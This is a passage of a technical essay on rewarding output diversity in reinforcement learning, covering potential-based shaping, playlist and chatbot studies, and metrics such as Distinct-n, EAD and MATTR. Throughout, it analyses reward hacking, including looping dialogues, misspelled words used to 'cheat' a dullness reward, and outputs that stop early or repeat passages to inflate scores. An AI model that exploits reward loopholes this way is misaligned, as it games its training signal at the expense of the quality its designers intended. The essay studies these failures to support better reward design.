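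Here $s'$ is the state after the action and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is 1 if later rewards count in full. In the bicycle example, going back now subtracts the 3 that going forward added, so a loop brings no bonus. Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a term leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever the potential is. They also proved that any other kind of added reward can change which policies are best in some problems.

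The proof needs care when an episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, added up the shaping payments over an episode of $N$ steps and found that they come to

$$\gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same whatever the policy does, so it can't affect which policy is best. But the final state $s_N$ depends on the policy's actions, so if different endings have different potentials, the leftover term rewards some endings more than others.

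Grześ gives an example with two possible endings, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Starting from a state with zero potential, the policy gets $1000\gamma$ in total for the first and $100 + 10\gamma$ for the second, so it will choose the ending with zero reward for any $\gamma$ above about 0.10. The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, so that the last step cancels the shaping rewards from earlier steps. Setting the last shaping reward to zero, which Grześ had suggested in earlier work, isn't enough, because the states just before the end can differ in potential too.

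This doesn't contradict the 1999 theorem if we imagine that time continues after the episode ends. A learner that stayed in the final state forever would lose $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s_N)$ at every further step, and the discounted losses would add up to exactly the leftover term. In real training, the episode ends before any of these losses occur.

Giving the end state a potential is also harmless when there is only one end state. In Klassen's example, the bicycle's goal has a potential of 9, and every completed ride ends there, so every completed ride gets the same 9. But a text generator has as many end states as texts it could write, and a diversity score is meant to distinguish between them.

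Later work treats zero potential at the end of an episode as the standard condition. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) imposes it at the last step of each episode, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes it as the only requirement on the potential when episodes are finite. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately breaks the condition because, if the only reward is for reaching a goal, zero potential at the end gives every failed attempt the same total, however close it came. It keeps non-zero potentials at the end and gives up the guarantee in the hope of faster learning.

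### DIVER and the missing condition

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, apply potential-based shaping to language models that solve mathematics problems. Their method, DIVER, samples a group of responses to each problem, measures how much each differs from the others, and uses this diversity score, $d$, as the potential. They state a theorem that adding the resulting shaping rewards leaves the best policies unchanged for any constant weight $\lambda$, but they include no condition on the final state.

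Their own arithmetic shows why it needs one. They add up the payments for a response $o$ of $T$ tokens to a question $q$, set the diversity of the bare question to zero, and get

$$\gamma^T d([q, o])$$

This is the discounted diversity of the finished response. The model's total reward is therefore 1 for a correct answer plus $\lambda$ times that diversity, the same as if Hu and colleagues had added the diversity score directly to the reward. They reject that option a few lines earlier, arguing that it can change the best policy.

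A small example contradicts the theorem. Suppose a model always writes the same correct solution. Its original reward is 1, the maximum, so its policy is optimal. By one of DIVER's measures (average dissimilarity in wording), its diversity is zero, so its total reward after shaping is still 1. Now suppose another model picks at random between two correct solutions that have a dissimilarity of 0.6. Its original reward is also 1, but on average half of the other responses in the group differ from any given one, so its average diversity is 0.3. With $\gamma = 1$ and the paper's weight of $\lambda = 0.1$, its total reward is 1.03, so the first model's policy is no longer optimal after shaping.

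The proof goes wrong at the last token. It lowers the value of every state by $\lambda d$. The shaping reward for moving to a state adds $\lambda\gamma d$, which the state's lower value normally cancels. But a finished response has no future rewards, so its value is zero with or without shaping, and the last shaping reward is not cancelled. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025), which Hu and colleagues cite in support of their scheme, states the missing condition and explains that shaping normally subtracts each potential in the next transition, but no transition follows the last state.

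A model that can reliably solve a problem would still solve it with a diversity reward added, since correctness is worth 1 and diversity at most 0.1. A model that can't will sometimes have to trade accuracy against diversity. Suppose a conventional approach works 50% of the time with a diversity score of 0.1, and an unusual one works 48% of the time with a score of 0.6. If every response earns 0.1 times its diversity score, the conventional approach averages a reward of 0.51 and the unusual one 0.54, so training favours the less accurate approach.

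In practice, DIVER rewards diversity only when the answer is correct, caps the diversity score at 0.65 and lowers $\lambda$ during training. These safeguards aren't part of the theorem, but they probably protect accuracy more than the theorem does. In the example, the average rewards become 0.505 and 0.509, so the less accurate approach still has the higher average, but only slightly. Correct answers now receive between 1 and 1.065 and wrong answers receive 0, so the approach with the highest expected reward is at most about 6% less likely to succeed than the most accurate one (for example, 47% instead of 50%).

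This limit applies to the expected reward, but GRPO doesn't train on that reward directly. It subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. When every response in a group is correct, the rewards differ only in diversity, so $\lambda$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The most unusual response then gets the same advantage whether $\lambda$ is 0.01 or 10. Lowering $\lambda$ therefore makes diversity less important in groups with both right and wrong answers, but not in groups where every answer is right.

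The form of the diversity score also matters, because the rewards add up to it. DIVER's second measure is the share of a response's formulas that appear in no other response in the group. Like Distinct-1, it is a ratio with a maximum of 1. A response with a single formula reaches that maximum if no other response uses the formula, and adding another formula raises the expected score only if its chance of being unique exceeds the current share. Discounting would introduce a separate length bias, which $\gamma = 1$ avoids. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the reward would shrink to 37% of its value for a response of 1,000 tokens and to 14% for one of 2,000.

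One can argue that rewarding diversity in this way helps a model explore more solutions, and Hu and colleagues report better results on mathematics tests. But the theorem doesn't apply, so the case for this reward has to rest on those results.

### Setting the final potential to zero

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, do include the condition. They train models on questions whose answers can depend on who is answering, with a reward that combines accuracy and diversity:

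$$R = \delta R_{\text{acc}} + (1-\delta) R_{\text{div}}$$

In the proof, $R_{\text{div}}$ is a change in potential, and the potential of a finished response is zero. The shaping rewards therefore add only $-(1-\delta)\Phi(s_0)$ to the total reward. This amount is the same for every response to a given question, so shaping doesn't change which policies are best, and the proof holds.

But a constant can't encourage diversity in GRPO. All the responses in a group answer the same question, so they get the same constant, and subtracting the group's average removes it. Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that the diversity term helps because it varies within a group. When the answers are all right or all wrong, their accuracy scores are the same, so differences in diversity provide the training signal. This can be true only of a term that differs between responses, but the term in their proof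 has the same total for all of them.

The reward they describe using in training varies with the response, because they calculate it from the response's text as an equally weighted average of eight measures, including a distinct n-gram score. It can produce a signal in a group of equally accurate answers, but it can also change which answers are best, as in DIVER.

Applying the zero condition to Distinct-1 gives the same result. For the playlist A, B, C, A, the changes in score are 1, 0, 0 and −1/4, and a final reward of −3/4 brings the total to zero, as it would be for any other playlist. Such rewards might still help a learner that judges actions before the end of an episode, by giving it earlier hints about the main reward's goal, but they can't make variety part of that goal. A designer who adds a diversity reward usually wants outputs that the original reward would not have favoured,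 so a guarantee that the best policy stays the same would defeat the purpose.

### The five schemes compared

The middle columns below give the extra credit for a new artist over a repeat in a list that runs to 30 songs.

| How the policy receives Distinct-1 | Length | At song 2 | At song 30 | What earns the most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Once, for the finished list | Free to stop | 0.03 | 0.03 | A single song (or any list without repeats) |
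| After every song, all payments added up | Free to stop | 2.99 | 0.03 | The longest possible list, with new artists early |
| After every song, each choice credited with its own payment | 30 songs | 0.50 | 0.03 | New artists throughout, but with little pressure late in the list |
| After every song, each choice credited with all later payments | 30 songs | 2.99 | 0.03 | New artists throughout or, if their number is limited, as early as possible |
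| As changes in the score, each choice credited with all later changes | Either | 0.03 | 0.03 | The most different artists if the length is fixed; a single song (or any list without repeats) if it is not |

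## Training on a substitute objective instead of Distinct-n

A designer who wants variety can train on a different formula, called a *substitute objective*, and keep Distinct-n for the final test. The substitute can avoid Distinct-n's length bias, but a policy may learn other ways to score well on it without producing much variety. Shih and Chi used a substitute objective for their playlists, and chatbot researchers have tried several versions of this approach.

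### The playlist study

Shih and Chi started from an existing recommendation method that gives every song an *embedding*, a position in an abstract space based on which users listen to which songs. To make a playlist, the method takes a seed song and adds its nearest neighbours. Several of these playlists had songs by only one artist or from only one album, and Shih and Chi wanted more variety.

Their data consisted of 10,000 playlists of 30 songs each from KKBOX, a streaming company in Taiwan, with 45,243 different songs in total. They first trained a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, on playlists made by the nearest-neighbour method. It learned to assign every song a probability of coming next, given the list so far. They then refined this pretrained model by policy gradient to produce four new models, each trained with a different mixture of rewards.

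They tested for diversity with Distinct-1 over artists but, because of its bias towards shorter lists, did not use it as the reward. In its place they used the distance between neighbouring songs:

$$R_1 = -\log\big|\,d(\text{last song}, \text{next song}) - C\,\big|$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two embeddings and $C$ is a target distance the designer chooses. (Shih and Chi don't give the value they used.) The reward is highest when the next song is the target distance from the last one, and it falls if the song is closer or further away. The formula doesn't include the length of the list, so the same pair of songs earns the same reward wherever it appears in a playlist.

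A policy trained only on $R_1$ could pick any song at the right distance, however badly it fitted the rest of the playlist. Shih and Chi therefore added a coherence term, the log-probability of the song under the pretrained model:

$$R_4 = \log \Pr(\text{next song} \mid \text{list so far})$$

They also had a reward for songs that few people play ($R_2$) and one for older songs ($R_3$).

### How the two terms choose a song

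The model they trained for diversity gave $R_1$ and $R_4$ a weight of 0.5 each. If $g$ is the gap between a song's distance and the target, and $p$ is its probability under the pretrained model, its total reward is

$$0.5\,R_1 + 0.5\,R_4 = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p}{g}$$

The reward therefore ranks songs by $p/g$. To get the same reward, a song that misses the target by twice as much must be twice as probable. The table shows three invented candidates with a target distance of 1.

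| Candidate | Distance from last song | Gap $g$ | Probability $p$ | $p/g$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another song from the same album | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| A related song by another artist | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| A song for a quite different audience | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |

The pretrained model would choose the song from the same album four times as often as the related song, but the new reward ranks the related song first. The third song scores poorly on both terms. In this example, the substitute moves the playlist away from the nearest neighbours without making it random, as Shih and Chi wanted.

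### Results

The last column below converts each Distinct-1 score into the average number of artists in a 30-song playlist.

| Model | Weight on $R_1$ | Weight on coherence | Other rewards | Distinct-1 | Artists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbours | – | – | – | 0.32 | 9.6 |
| Pretrained network | – | – | – | 0.39 | 11.7 |
| Trained for older songs | 0 | 0.5 | age 0.5 | 0.40 | 12.0 |
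| Trained for little-played songs | 0 | 0.5 | novelty 0.5 | 0.42 | 12.6 |
| Trained for diversity | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0.44 | 13.2 |
| Trained on everything | 0.2 | 0.4 | age 0.2, novelty 0.2 | 0.49 | 14.7 |

Training the diversity model on $R_1$ and coherence added about one and a half artists per playlist. But the model trained on all four rewards did even better, although it gave $R_1$ less than half the weight. Shih and Chi attribute this to the difference between $R_1$, which they used to train the diversity model, and Distinct-1, which they used to test it.

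That explains why the diversity model need not come first, but not why a model with less of the same reward beat it. The novelty reward may not explain this either. On its own it raised Distinct-1 to 0.42, perhaps because little-played songs come from a wider range of artists, but the combined model hardly played more obscure music than the pretrained one. It scored 0.18 on the study's popularity measure (lower means less played), against 0.20 for the pretrained model and 0.05 for the novelty model. The average release year also moved by less than a year.

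Some of the gap could be due to chance. Shih and Chi give one score per model and don't report how much scores vary between training runs. When they varied the weight on novelty in a separate experiment, the results generally moved in the expected direction but not smoothly, and Shih and Chi suggest that one model had found a good policy sooner than the others. I wouldn't read much into a difference of 0.05, which is also the whole gain from $R_1$ over the pretrained model.

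The study also has no run with Distinct-1 as the reward, so its warning is an untested argument. For playlists that always have 30 songs, Distinct-1 might even have worked better than $R_1$, since the bias towards short lists then mostly adds noise.

### Two artists taking turns

$R_1$ depends only on the last song and the next one. Suppose two artists have 15 songs each, and every song by one is almost exactly the target distance from every song by the other. A 30-song playlist that alternates between them gets close to the highest possible $R_1$ at every step. Its Distinct-1 is 2/30, or about 0.07, far below that of even the nearest-neighbour playlists.

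A playlist with 30 different artists can easily score lower than an alternating one. If each song in the varied playlist misses the target by 0.1, its average $R_1$ is 2.3, while an alternating playlist that misses by 0.001 averages 6.9. Each tenfold improvement in accuracy adds another 2.3, without limit, however little difference a listener would hear.

If a playlist may repeat songs, the best possible policy for $R_1$ alone is to alternate between two songs. Of the catalogue's roughly one billion pairs of songs, one must come closest to the target distance. Since the distance is the same in both directions, a policy that reaches that pair can do no better than to keep alternating between the two songs, which could be by the same artist.

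A chatbot has shown the same kind of behaviour in practice. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, trained a chatbot by having two copies talk to each other. Shih and Chi cite the paper, and its reward has a similar design. Half the weight went to a coherence term and a quarter to making replies easy to answer. The remaining quarter went to a penalty for similarity between two consecutive turns by the same speaker:

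$$r_2 = -\log \cos(h_i, h_{i+1})$$

where $h_i$ and $h_{i+1}$ are the network's numerical representations of the two turns.

Some of the conversations still looped. In one, the first speaker gives the name Daniel, the second asks "How old are you?", and the first answers "Twelve" and asks for the second's name. The second speaker is also called Daniel, and the three lines repeat with the roles reversed. Each speaker's consecutive lines always differ, so the penalty stays low. The three lines contain nine words, all different, so Distinct-1 is 1 after one round and 0.1 after ten.

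Still, the chatbot was better than the system it started from, which chose replies by mutual information. Its Distinct-1 was 0.017, against 0.011 for the earlier system, although Distinct was used only for evaluation. Human judges preferred its simulated conversations 72% of the time and the earlier system's 12%. A reward can have an obvious loophole and still improve a model, especially if training stops before the policy exploits it much. Li and colleagues blame the cycles on the chatbot's short input, which was only the previous two turns.

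### What the coherence term prevents

The playlist model's coherence term covers a longer history. It uses the probability of a song given everything in the list so far, so it can penalize repeating a song from two steps earlier. The nearest neighbours of a seed are all different songs, so a network trained on lists of them should learn that songs rarely repeat.

If alternating narrows the gap from 0.1 to 0.001, it multiplies $1/g$ by 100. In the diversity model, the coherence term outweighs that gain only if the returning song is less than a hundredth as probable as the alternative. In the combined model, where coherence has twice the weight of $R_1$, the song only has to be less than a tenth as probable (leaving aside novelty and age). A returning song is probably not improbable enough to meet either condition.

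Alternating between two artists with a new song each time is harder to rule out. The nearest-neighbour playlists average fewer than ten artists in 30 songs, so the pretrained model was trained on many repeated artists and is unlikely to assign a low probability to another repeat. The trained models averaged 12 to 15 artists, so they generally didn't collapse into two-artist lists. They avoided this because of tendencies inherited from the pretrained model, since $R_1$ doesn't discourage such lists.

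Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) show in *Sequence Tutor* that such a term can be useful and that it depends on the model behind it. They pretrained a network on 30,000 songs to write melodies, then rewarded it for following rules of music theory. With only the rules as a reward, the notes it chose had an average log-probability of −3.65 under the pretrained model. That corresponds to a probability of about 0.026, the same as picking at random from the 38 available actions. Models whose training included the pretrained probabilities stayed closer to real melodies, and listeners preferred them to the pretrained model.

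The pretrained melody model, however, was itself very repetitive. About 63% of its notes belonged to passages that repeated a note excessively. A term that rewards high probability under such a model encourages repetition. The music theory rules removed the problem by subtracting 100 points each time a note repeated too often, while some of the other rules added only 3.

Shih and Chi's coherence term is only part of the usual KL penalty, which also subtracts the policy's own log-probability for each choice. This subtraction rewards the policy for spreading its choices over several options. Jaques and colleagues explain that without it, the best policy always makes the same choice in the same situation. Everyone who starts a playlist from the same seed song would then get the same 30 songs. Distinct-1 would not reflect this repetition, because Shih and Chi calculate it separately for each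 playlist.

In the melody experiments, listeners rated the version with only the log-probability about as highly as one version with the full KL penalty. But Jaques and colleagues sampled notes in proportion to the trained model's scores instead of always taking the highest-scoring note, which restored some of the variety.

### Variety within a list and between lists

More recent music recommenders check the whole list for repeats. In *MuChator*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use GRPO to train a language model that recommends songs in Douyin Music, ByteDance's Chinese music app. One of the six rewards penalises repeated artists anywhere in the list, so a list that alternates between two artists would lose reward.

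For the final test, Liang and colleagues measure coverage, the share of the music catalogue that the model recommends across all requests. Coverage fell from 63.1% before reinforcement learning to 51.1% after it. They suggest that the training favoured songs that matched users' tastes and requests, at the expense of less popular music. A model can put ten different artists in every list and still recommend the same ten to everybody, so rewarding variety within lists does little to maintain coverage. The artist penalty may have helped slightly, since coverage was 48.4% without it and three other rule-based rewards, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the four.

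Bi, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *WeMusic-Agent*, address repetition between answers more directly. During training, their system samples eight answers to each request. If several answers recommend the same song, the best one keeps its full reward and each one after it loses more. For lists of songs, they reward one of their models for the number of different valid songs without dividing by length, which favours longer lists. The reward they later use for the final model also grows with the number of songs, up to an intended maximum of five.

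Another option is to use no formula for variety. In *Automatic Music Playlist Generation via Simulation-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Tomasi, Cauteruccio and colleagues at Spotify trained a model of listeners on past listening sessions, then rewarded a playlist generator according to whether the simulated listener would finish or skip each track. Variety affects the reward only if it changes those predictions. The generator could learn to exploit the listener model, just as it could exploit a diversity formula, but the researchers found that scores in the simulation correlated strongly with results from tests on real users.

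### Choosing replies by mutual information

The 2015 paper that introduced Distinct-n also used a substitute, but only to select replies from a finished model. Li and colleagues argued that chatbots say "I don't know" so often because it is a fairly probable reply to almost any message. They therefore looked for replies that are probable after this message in particular. If $S$ is the message and $T$ the reply, one version of their score is

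$$\log p(T \mid S) - \lambda \log p(T)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this is the *mutual information* between the message and the reply, meaning how much more probable the message makes the reply. Suppose someone asks the chatbot's age. "I don't know" has a probability of 0.02 after this question and 0.01 in general, while "Twenty-five" has probabilities of 0.005 and 0.0001. "I don't know" is four times as probable after the question, but with $\lambda = 0.5$ it scores about −1.6 and "Twenty-five" scores about −0.7, so the more specific answer ranks higher.

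This score also has a loophole. Ungrammatical sentences are generally improbable, so subtracting $\log p(T)$ raises their scores. In theory, the other term should outweigh this effect when $\lambda$ is below 1, but the system still tended to pick ungrammatical replies. Li and colleagues addressed this by subtracting the general probability only for the first few words, since the errors tended to come later in the sentence.

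Their other version looks at the probability in both directions:

$$(1-\lambda)\log p(T \mid S) + \lambda \log p(S \mid T)$$

The second term is high if one could guess the message from the reply. "I don't know" gives almost no clue to the question, so it scores badly. This term requires a complete reply, so Li and colleagues generated a long list of candidates with the standard model and then reranked them. They also added a term for length when reranking. They chose the weights using BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human replies, and used Distinct only for evaluation.

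Reranking limits how far the system can exploit the score, because every candidate is already fairly probable under the standard model and most are grammatical. A reinforcement-learning policy is not restricted to such candidates, so it can gradually move towards replies that the standard model would almost never produce.

On Twitter conversations, the reranked replies had a Distinct-1 of 0.051, about half that of the translation-based systems, but human judges preferred the reranked replies. Five judges compared each pair of replies for 1,000 messages.

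| System | Distinct-1 | Average preference for the mutual-information system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard chatbot | 0.023 | 0.11 |
| Standard chatbot, choosing one word at a time | 0.032 | 0.08 |
| Translation-based | 0.098 | 0.29 |
| Translation-based with neural reranking | 0.101 | 0.28 |

The mutual-information system won every comparison, with the largest margins against the two systems with the highest Distinct-1. The judges had instructions to prefer specific replies to generic ones, a criterion related to diversity. The comparisons also suggest that the judges would have preferred the standard chatbot to the translation-based systems, although nobody compared those directly.

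When Li and colleagues added a method that penalises overlap between candidate replies, the wording became more varied but the content didn't. For example, "I haven't a clue" appeared in place of "I don't know". That change would raise the Distinct-n score, but human readers probably wouldn't consider it an improvement.

### AvgOut

Niu and Bansal (2020), in *AVGOUT*, did train on their substitute. They wanted a measure of dullness that would change with the model, because a chatbot that learns to avoid one set of stock phrases may adopt another. During training, they averaged the probability the model gave each vocabulary word across all positions in a batch of human-written replies. They then used these averages to update a running average $D$, giving each new batch a weight of 1%. A high value in $D$ means that the model relies heavily on that word at that point in training.

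For reinforcement learning, the model writes a reply of $N$ words, and Niu and Bansal look up the value $P_i$ of each word in $D$. The reward is

$$B_d = 1 - \frac{P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_N}{N_{\text{unique}}}$$

where $N_{\text{unique}}$ is the number of different words. In their example, four different words have values of 0.05, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01, so the reward is $1 - 0.36/4 = 0.91$. If the reply then repeats the first word, the sum rises to 0.41 but the denominator is still 4, and the reward falls to about 0.90.

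Niu and Bansal divide by the number of different words in order to discourage repetition. This also brings Distinct-1 back into the reward. The sum is $N$ times the average value $\bar{P}$, and $N_{\text{unique}}/N$ is the reply's Distinct-1, so one can rewrite the formula as

$$B_d = 1 - \frac{\bar{P}}{\text{Distinct-1}}$$

It also brings back a weaker form of the length bias. If the words in two replies have the same average value of 0.03, a short reply with no repeats earns 0.97, while a longer one with a Distinct-1 of 0.8 earns 0.9625. A reply made up of a single word that the model hardly ever uses earns nearly 1, so the reward alone gives the model no reason to write a second word.

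Niu and Bansal combine the reward with ordinary training on human replies, which limits exploitation by pulling the model towards normal wording and length. However, they found that the model "sometimes still cheats" by producing misspelled words, which are rarer than the correct spellings. They trained it on technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, where typing errors are common enough for a model to learn. Because of this cheating, they also asked people to rate the replies.

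They tested two other models that use the same running average. One directly penalizes reliance on common words, calculating the penalty from the model's probabilities instead of its written replies. The other receives a label with each message specifying how diverse the reply should be. The human ratings below are averages of scores for plausibility and richness of content.

| Model | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Human rating |
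| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard chatbot | 0.0074 | 0.0298 | 3.04 |
| Mutual information | 0.0076 | 0.0312 | 3.25 |
| VHRED (an earlier model with built-in randomness) | 0.0076 | 0.0474 | 3.33 |
| AvgOut as a direct penalty | 0.0082 | 0.0507 | 3.48 |
| AvgOut as a label | 0.0056 | 0.0301 | 3.65 |
| AvgOut as a reward | 0.0074 | 0.0354 | 3.25 |
| Direct penalty and reward together | 0.0074 | 0.0442 | 3.45 |

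The model trained on the reward had the same Distinct-1 as the standard chatbot. Its Distinct-2 and human rating were somewhat higher, so the reward seems to have helped in a way that Distinct-1 doesn't measure. The label model had the lowest Distinct-1 and the highest human rating. Longer replies may explain its low Distinct-1, since they would reduce the pooled score, but Niu and Bansal don't report average lengths.

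Distinct-1 correlates with the human ratings at about −0.5 across the seven models, and at about +0.6 when the label model is excluded. Seven models are too few to conclude much about Distinct-1 in general, but a designer who used it to choose among them would have ranked the best one last.

The reward had the lowest human rating of the three AvgOut methods. Niu and Bansal point out that reinforcement learning is usually harder to optimise than an ordinary training loss. Another advantage of the direct penalty is that the model can't reduce it by stopping early, because Niu and Bansal calculate it while the model reads human-written replies, whose length is fixed in advance.

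## Adjusting the score or adding a length term

A designer can also keep counting different words but correct for length. Some corrections change the divisor or compare only passages of equal length. Others keep the ratio unchanged and add a separate reward for longer outputs.

### Dividing by the count expected by chance

Expectation-Adjusted Distinct (EAD), the corrected score that Liu and colleagues proposed, divides by the expected count for the random machine described earlier instead of by the length. If a text has $C$ tokens, $D$ of them different, and the vocabulary has $V$ words, then

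$$\text{EAD} = \frac{D}{V\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{V}\right)^C\right]}$$

The machine scores 1 on average at any length. Real language uses words less evenly, and Liu and colleagues found no efficient way to calculate its expected count directly, so they assumed it was roughly proportional to the machine's. For English they suggest $V = 30{,}522$, the vocabulary size of BERT.

On a test set of everyday conversations, two dialogue methods tie on Distinct-1, but EAD scores the one with longer replies higher (0.052 versus 0.048), which agrees with the human ratings.

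To test the score more generally, Liu and colleagues took 100 sets of 15 replies from each of ten dialogue methods and asked at least three crowd workers to rate the diversity of each set. They then compared each method's ratings with its scores. In the table, Pearson's correlation measures how closely the ratings and scores follow a straight line, and the other two correlations compare only the rankings.

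| Correlation with human ratings | Everyday conversations: Distinct-1 | Everyday conversations: EAD | Film subtitles: Distinct-1 | Film subtitles: EAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pearson | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Spearman | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Kendall | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

EAD does better on every measure. The improvement is largest for the rankings on everyday conversations, where average reply lengths varied most (8.3 to 11.3 words, against 8.1 to 9.2 for the subtitles). There, one method whose replies averaged 10.6 words ranked below two others on Distinct-1 but above them on EAD. Human judges had also rated it well above both.

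Still, ten methods are a small sample, and one of them has by far the highest score and the highest human rating on everyday conversations. Without that method, the Pearson correlations for those conversations fall to about 0.34 for Distinct-1 and 0.40 for EAD. The instructions also favoured EAD somewhat. Liu and colleagues told the raters to judge whether a text was diverse for its length rather than count its different words, because new words are harder to add in a longer sentence.

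They also report that EAD failed on Twitter data, where it fell as texts got longer, probably because the site's length limit makes people pack more information into fewer words. They advise researchers to plot EAD against length on their own training data before using the metric, and they consider it unfair to methods with longer outputs on data like Twitter's.

The size of the test set may explain much of EAD's stability elsewhere. If vocabulary grows with length to the power of 0.6, as in the earlier examples, Distinct-1 falls by 24% between 20,000 and 40,000 tokens, while EAD changes by at most about 2%. Liu and colleagues scored 2,000 sentences at a time, so sentences of 10 to 20 words fall in this range. Between 60,000 and 120,000 tokens, EAD would rise by about a third, because the divisor has almost reached $V$ and real vocabulary keeps growing. At a few hundred tokens, EAD would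 fall almost as fast as Distinct-1 as length increased.

### EAD as a reward for single responses

A reward usually applies to a single response, which is far too short for the correction to matter.

| Tokens scored together | EAD's divisor | EAD compared with Distinct-1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 49.96 | 0.08% higher |
| 200 | 199.3 | 0.3% higher |
| 1,000 | 984 | 1.6% higher |
| 10,000 | 8,527 | 17% higher |
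| 50,000 | 24,591 | 103% higher |

Suppose a response has 200 tokens, 120 of them distinct, and its first 50 tokens include 40 distinct ones. Stopping at 50 tokens would raise Distinct-1 from 0.600 to 0.800 and EAD from 0.602 to 0.801, so the incentive to stop early is almost as strong under EAD.

The rule for whether to add another token hardly changes either. Under Distinct-1, the chance $p$ that the token is new must exceed $D/C$. With EAD the condition is

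$$p > \left(1 - \frac{1}{V}\right)^{C} \times \text{EAD}$$

For a 50-token response with 40 different tokens, this lowers the threshold from 0.800 to 0.799.

Distinct-1 gives every text without repeats a score of 1, but EAD scores these texts higher the longer they are, because randomly chosen words would be expected to repeat more in a longer text. A single word scores exactly 1 and 50 different words score 1.0008. The highest possible score is about 1.58, for a text that lists the whole vocabulary once. Liu and colleagues say scores above 1 are possible but extremely rare. That is true of large test sets, but any single response of two or more words without a repeat scores above 1.

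In principle, EAD rewards a policy for writing more, but only if it hardly ever repeats a word. A text with just one repeat needs 248 tokens to outscore a one-word answer. Ordinary English prose of that length repeats dozens of words, so a policy that writes normally would still score higher by stopping after one word.

Researchers who use EAD for evaluation sometimes cap it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) averages it over n-grams of one to five tokens and limits the score to the range from 0 to 1. Used as a reward, a capped score would remove the small bonus for word lists and give one-word answers the same score as the best possible text.

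A smaller $V$ would make the correction matter sooner, but it creates the opposite problem by giving the policy a strong incentive to write at length. With $V = 300$, the divisor never exceeds 300, so the score on long outputs is close to the number of different words divided by 300. A response with 1,000 different words would score about 3.5. Liu and colleagues believe that the value of $V$ makes little difference above about 30,000. That holds for short texts, where EAD barely differs from Distinct-1, but for 50,000 pooled tokens, doubling $V$ from about 30,000 to 60,000 lowers the score by more than a quarter.

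Scoring a whole batch of responses together would also make the correction take effect. But all the responses would share one score, so the reward wouldn't indicate which of them had added variety.

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, applied EAD to single texts. They collected human ratings of 200 short stories, half written by people and half by language models. EAD correlated weakly and negatively with ratings of surprise, originality and value, but none of the correlations were statistically significant. Tutone and colleagues suggest that readers may experience too much lexical variety as inconsistency. Length could also explain the correlations, since longer stories tend to get a lower EAD and readers may find them better developed. These results give a designer little reason to expect that raising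 a story's EAD would make it seem more creative.

### Averaging over a moving window

The *moving-average type-token ratio* (MATTR) avoids the length problem by always measuring the ratio over the same number of words. Michael Covington and Joe McFall developed it at the University of Georgia and published it in 2010. One chooses a window of $w$ tokens, calculates the ratio for tokens 1 to $w$, then for tokens 2 to $w+1$, and so on to the end, and averages the results. For a text of $N$ tokens,

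$$\text{MATTR} = \frac{1}{N - w + 1} \sum_{i=1}^{N-w+1} \frac{D_i}{w}$$

where $D_i$ is the number of different tokens in window $i$.

"The dog saw the cat and the cat ran" has five windows of five words, with 4, 5, 4, 3 and 4 different words. Its MATTR is therefore 20/25, or 0.80. Repeating the sentence once lowers Distinct-1 from 0.67 to 0.33, but MATTR rises from 0.80 to 0.81.

This makes MATTR a much better reward than EAD for a policy that can choose when to stop. Once an output is longer than the window, adding more text of the same kind doesn't change the expected score, so the policy gains nothing on average by writing less. But MATTR can't detect a repeat that is further away than the length of the window, so the score doesn't fall when the policy copies a sentence at that distance, even though the copy contains no new words.

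A policy can get a MATTR of 1 at any output length by repeating a passage of $w$ different words, because every window then contains each word exactly once. With a window of 20, ten copies of a 20-word sentence without repeated words have a MATTR of 1 but a Distinct-1 of 0.10.

A larger window forces the policy to use a longer loop. Covington's *MATTR User Manual* (2007) recommends a window of 100 words or less for detecting repetition and a larger one for estimating the size of a writer's vocabulary. The window can't be longer than the text, according to the documentation for *compute_mattr* (2024), a function in the R package quanteda.textstats, so a designer must decide how to score shorter outputs. If they're scored with the plain ratio, a one-word answer gets a perfect score again.

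Bestgen, in *Estimating Lexical Diversity Using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)*, points out that the measure also gives more weight to words in the middle of a text. A token there falls in $w$ windows, while the first and last tokens each fall in only one. Bestgen's example is an artificial text of 200 tokens, in which 48 words occur once and a single word fills the other 152 places. With a window of 50, the text scores 0.176 if all the unique words are at one end, 0.338 if they are in the middle and 0.10 if they are split between the two ends. A policy could therefore raise its reward by moving repetitive passages to the beginning and end. The effect is smaller in long texts, where the ends are a smaller share of the whole.

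For an overall score, Bestgen prefers HD-D, the average ratio over all possible samples of a fixed number of tokens from anywhere in the text. HD-D gives every token the same weight and counts repeats at any distance. A passage of 50 different words repeated a hundred times would have a MATTR of 1 with a window of 50, but an HD-D of only about 0.64 with samples of 50. HD-D has the same difficulty with outputs shorter than the sample.

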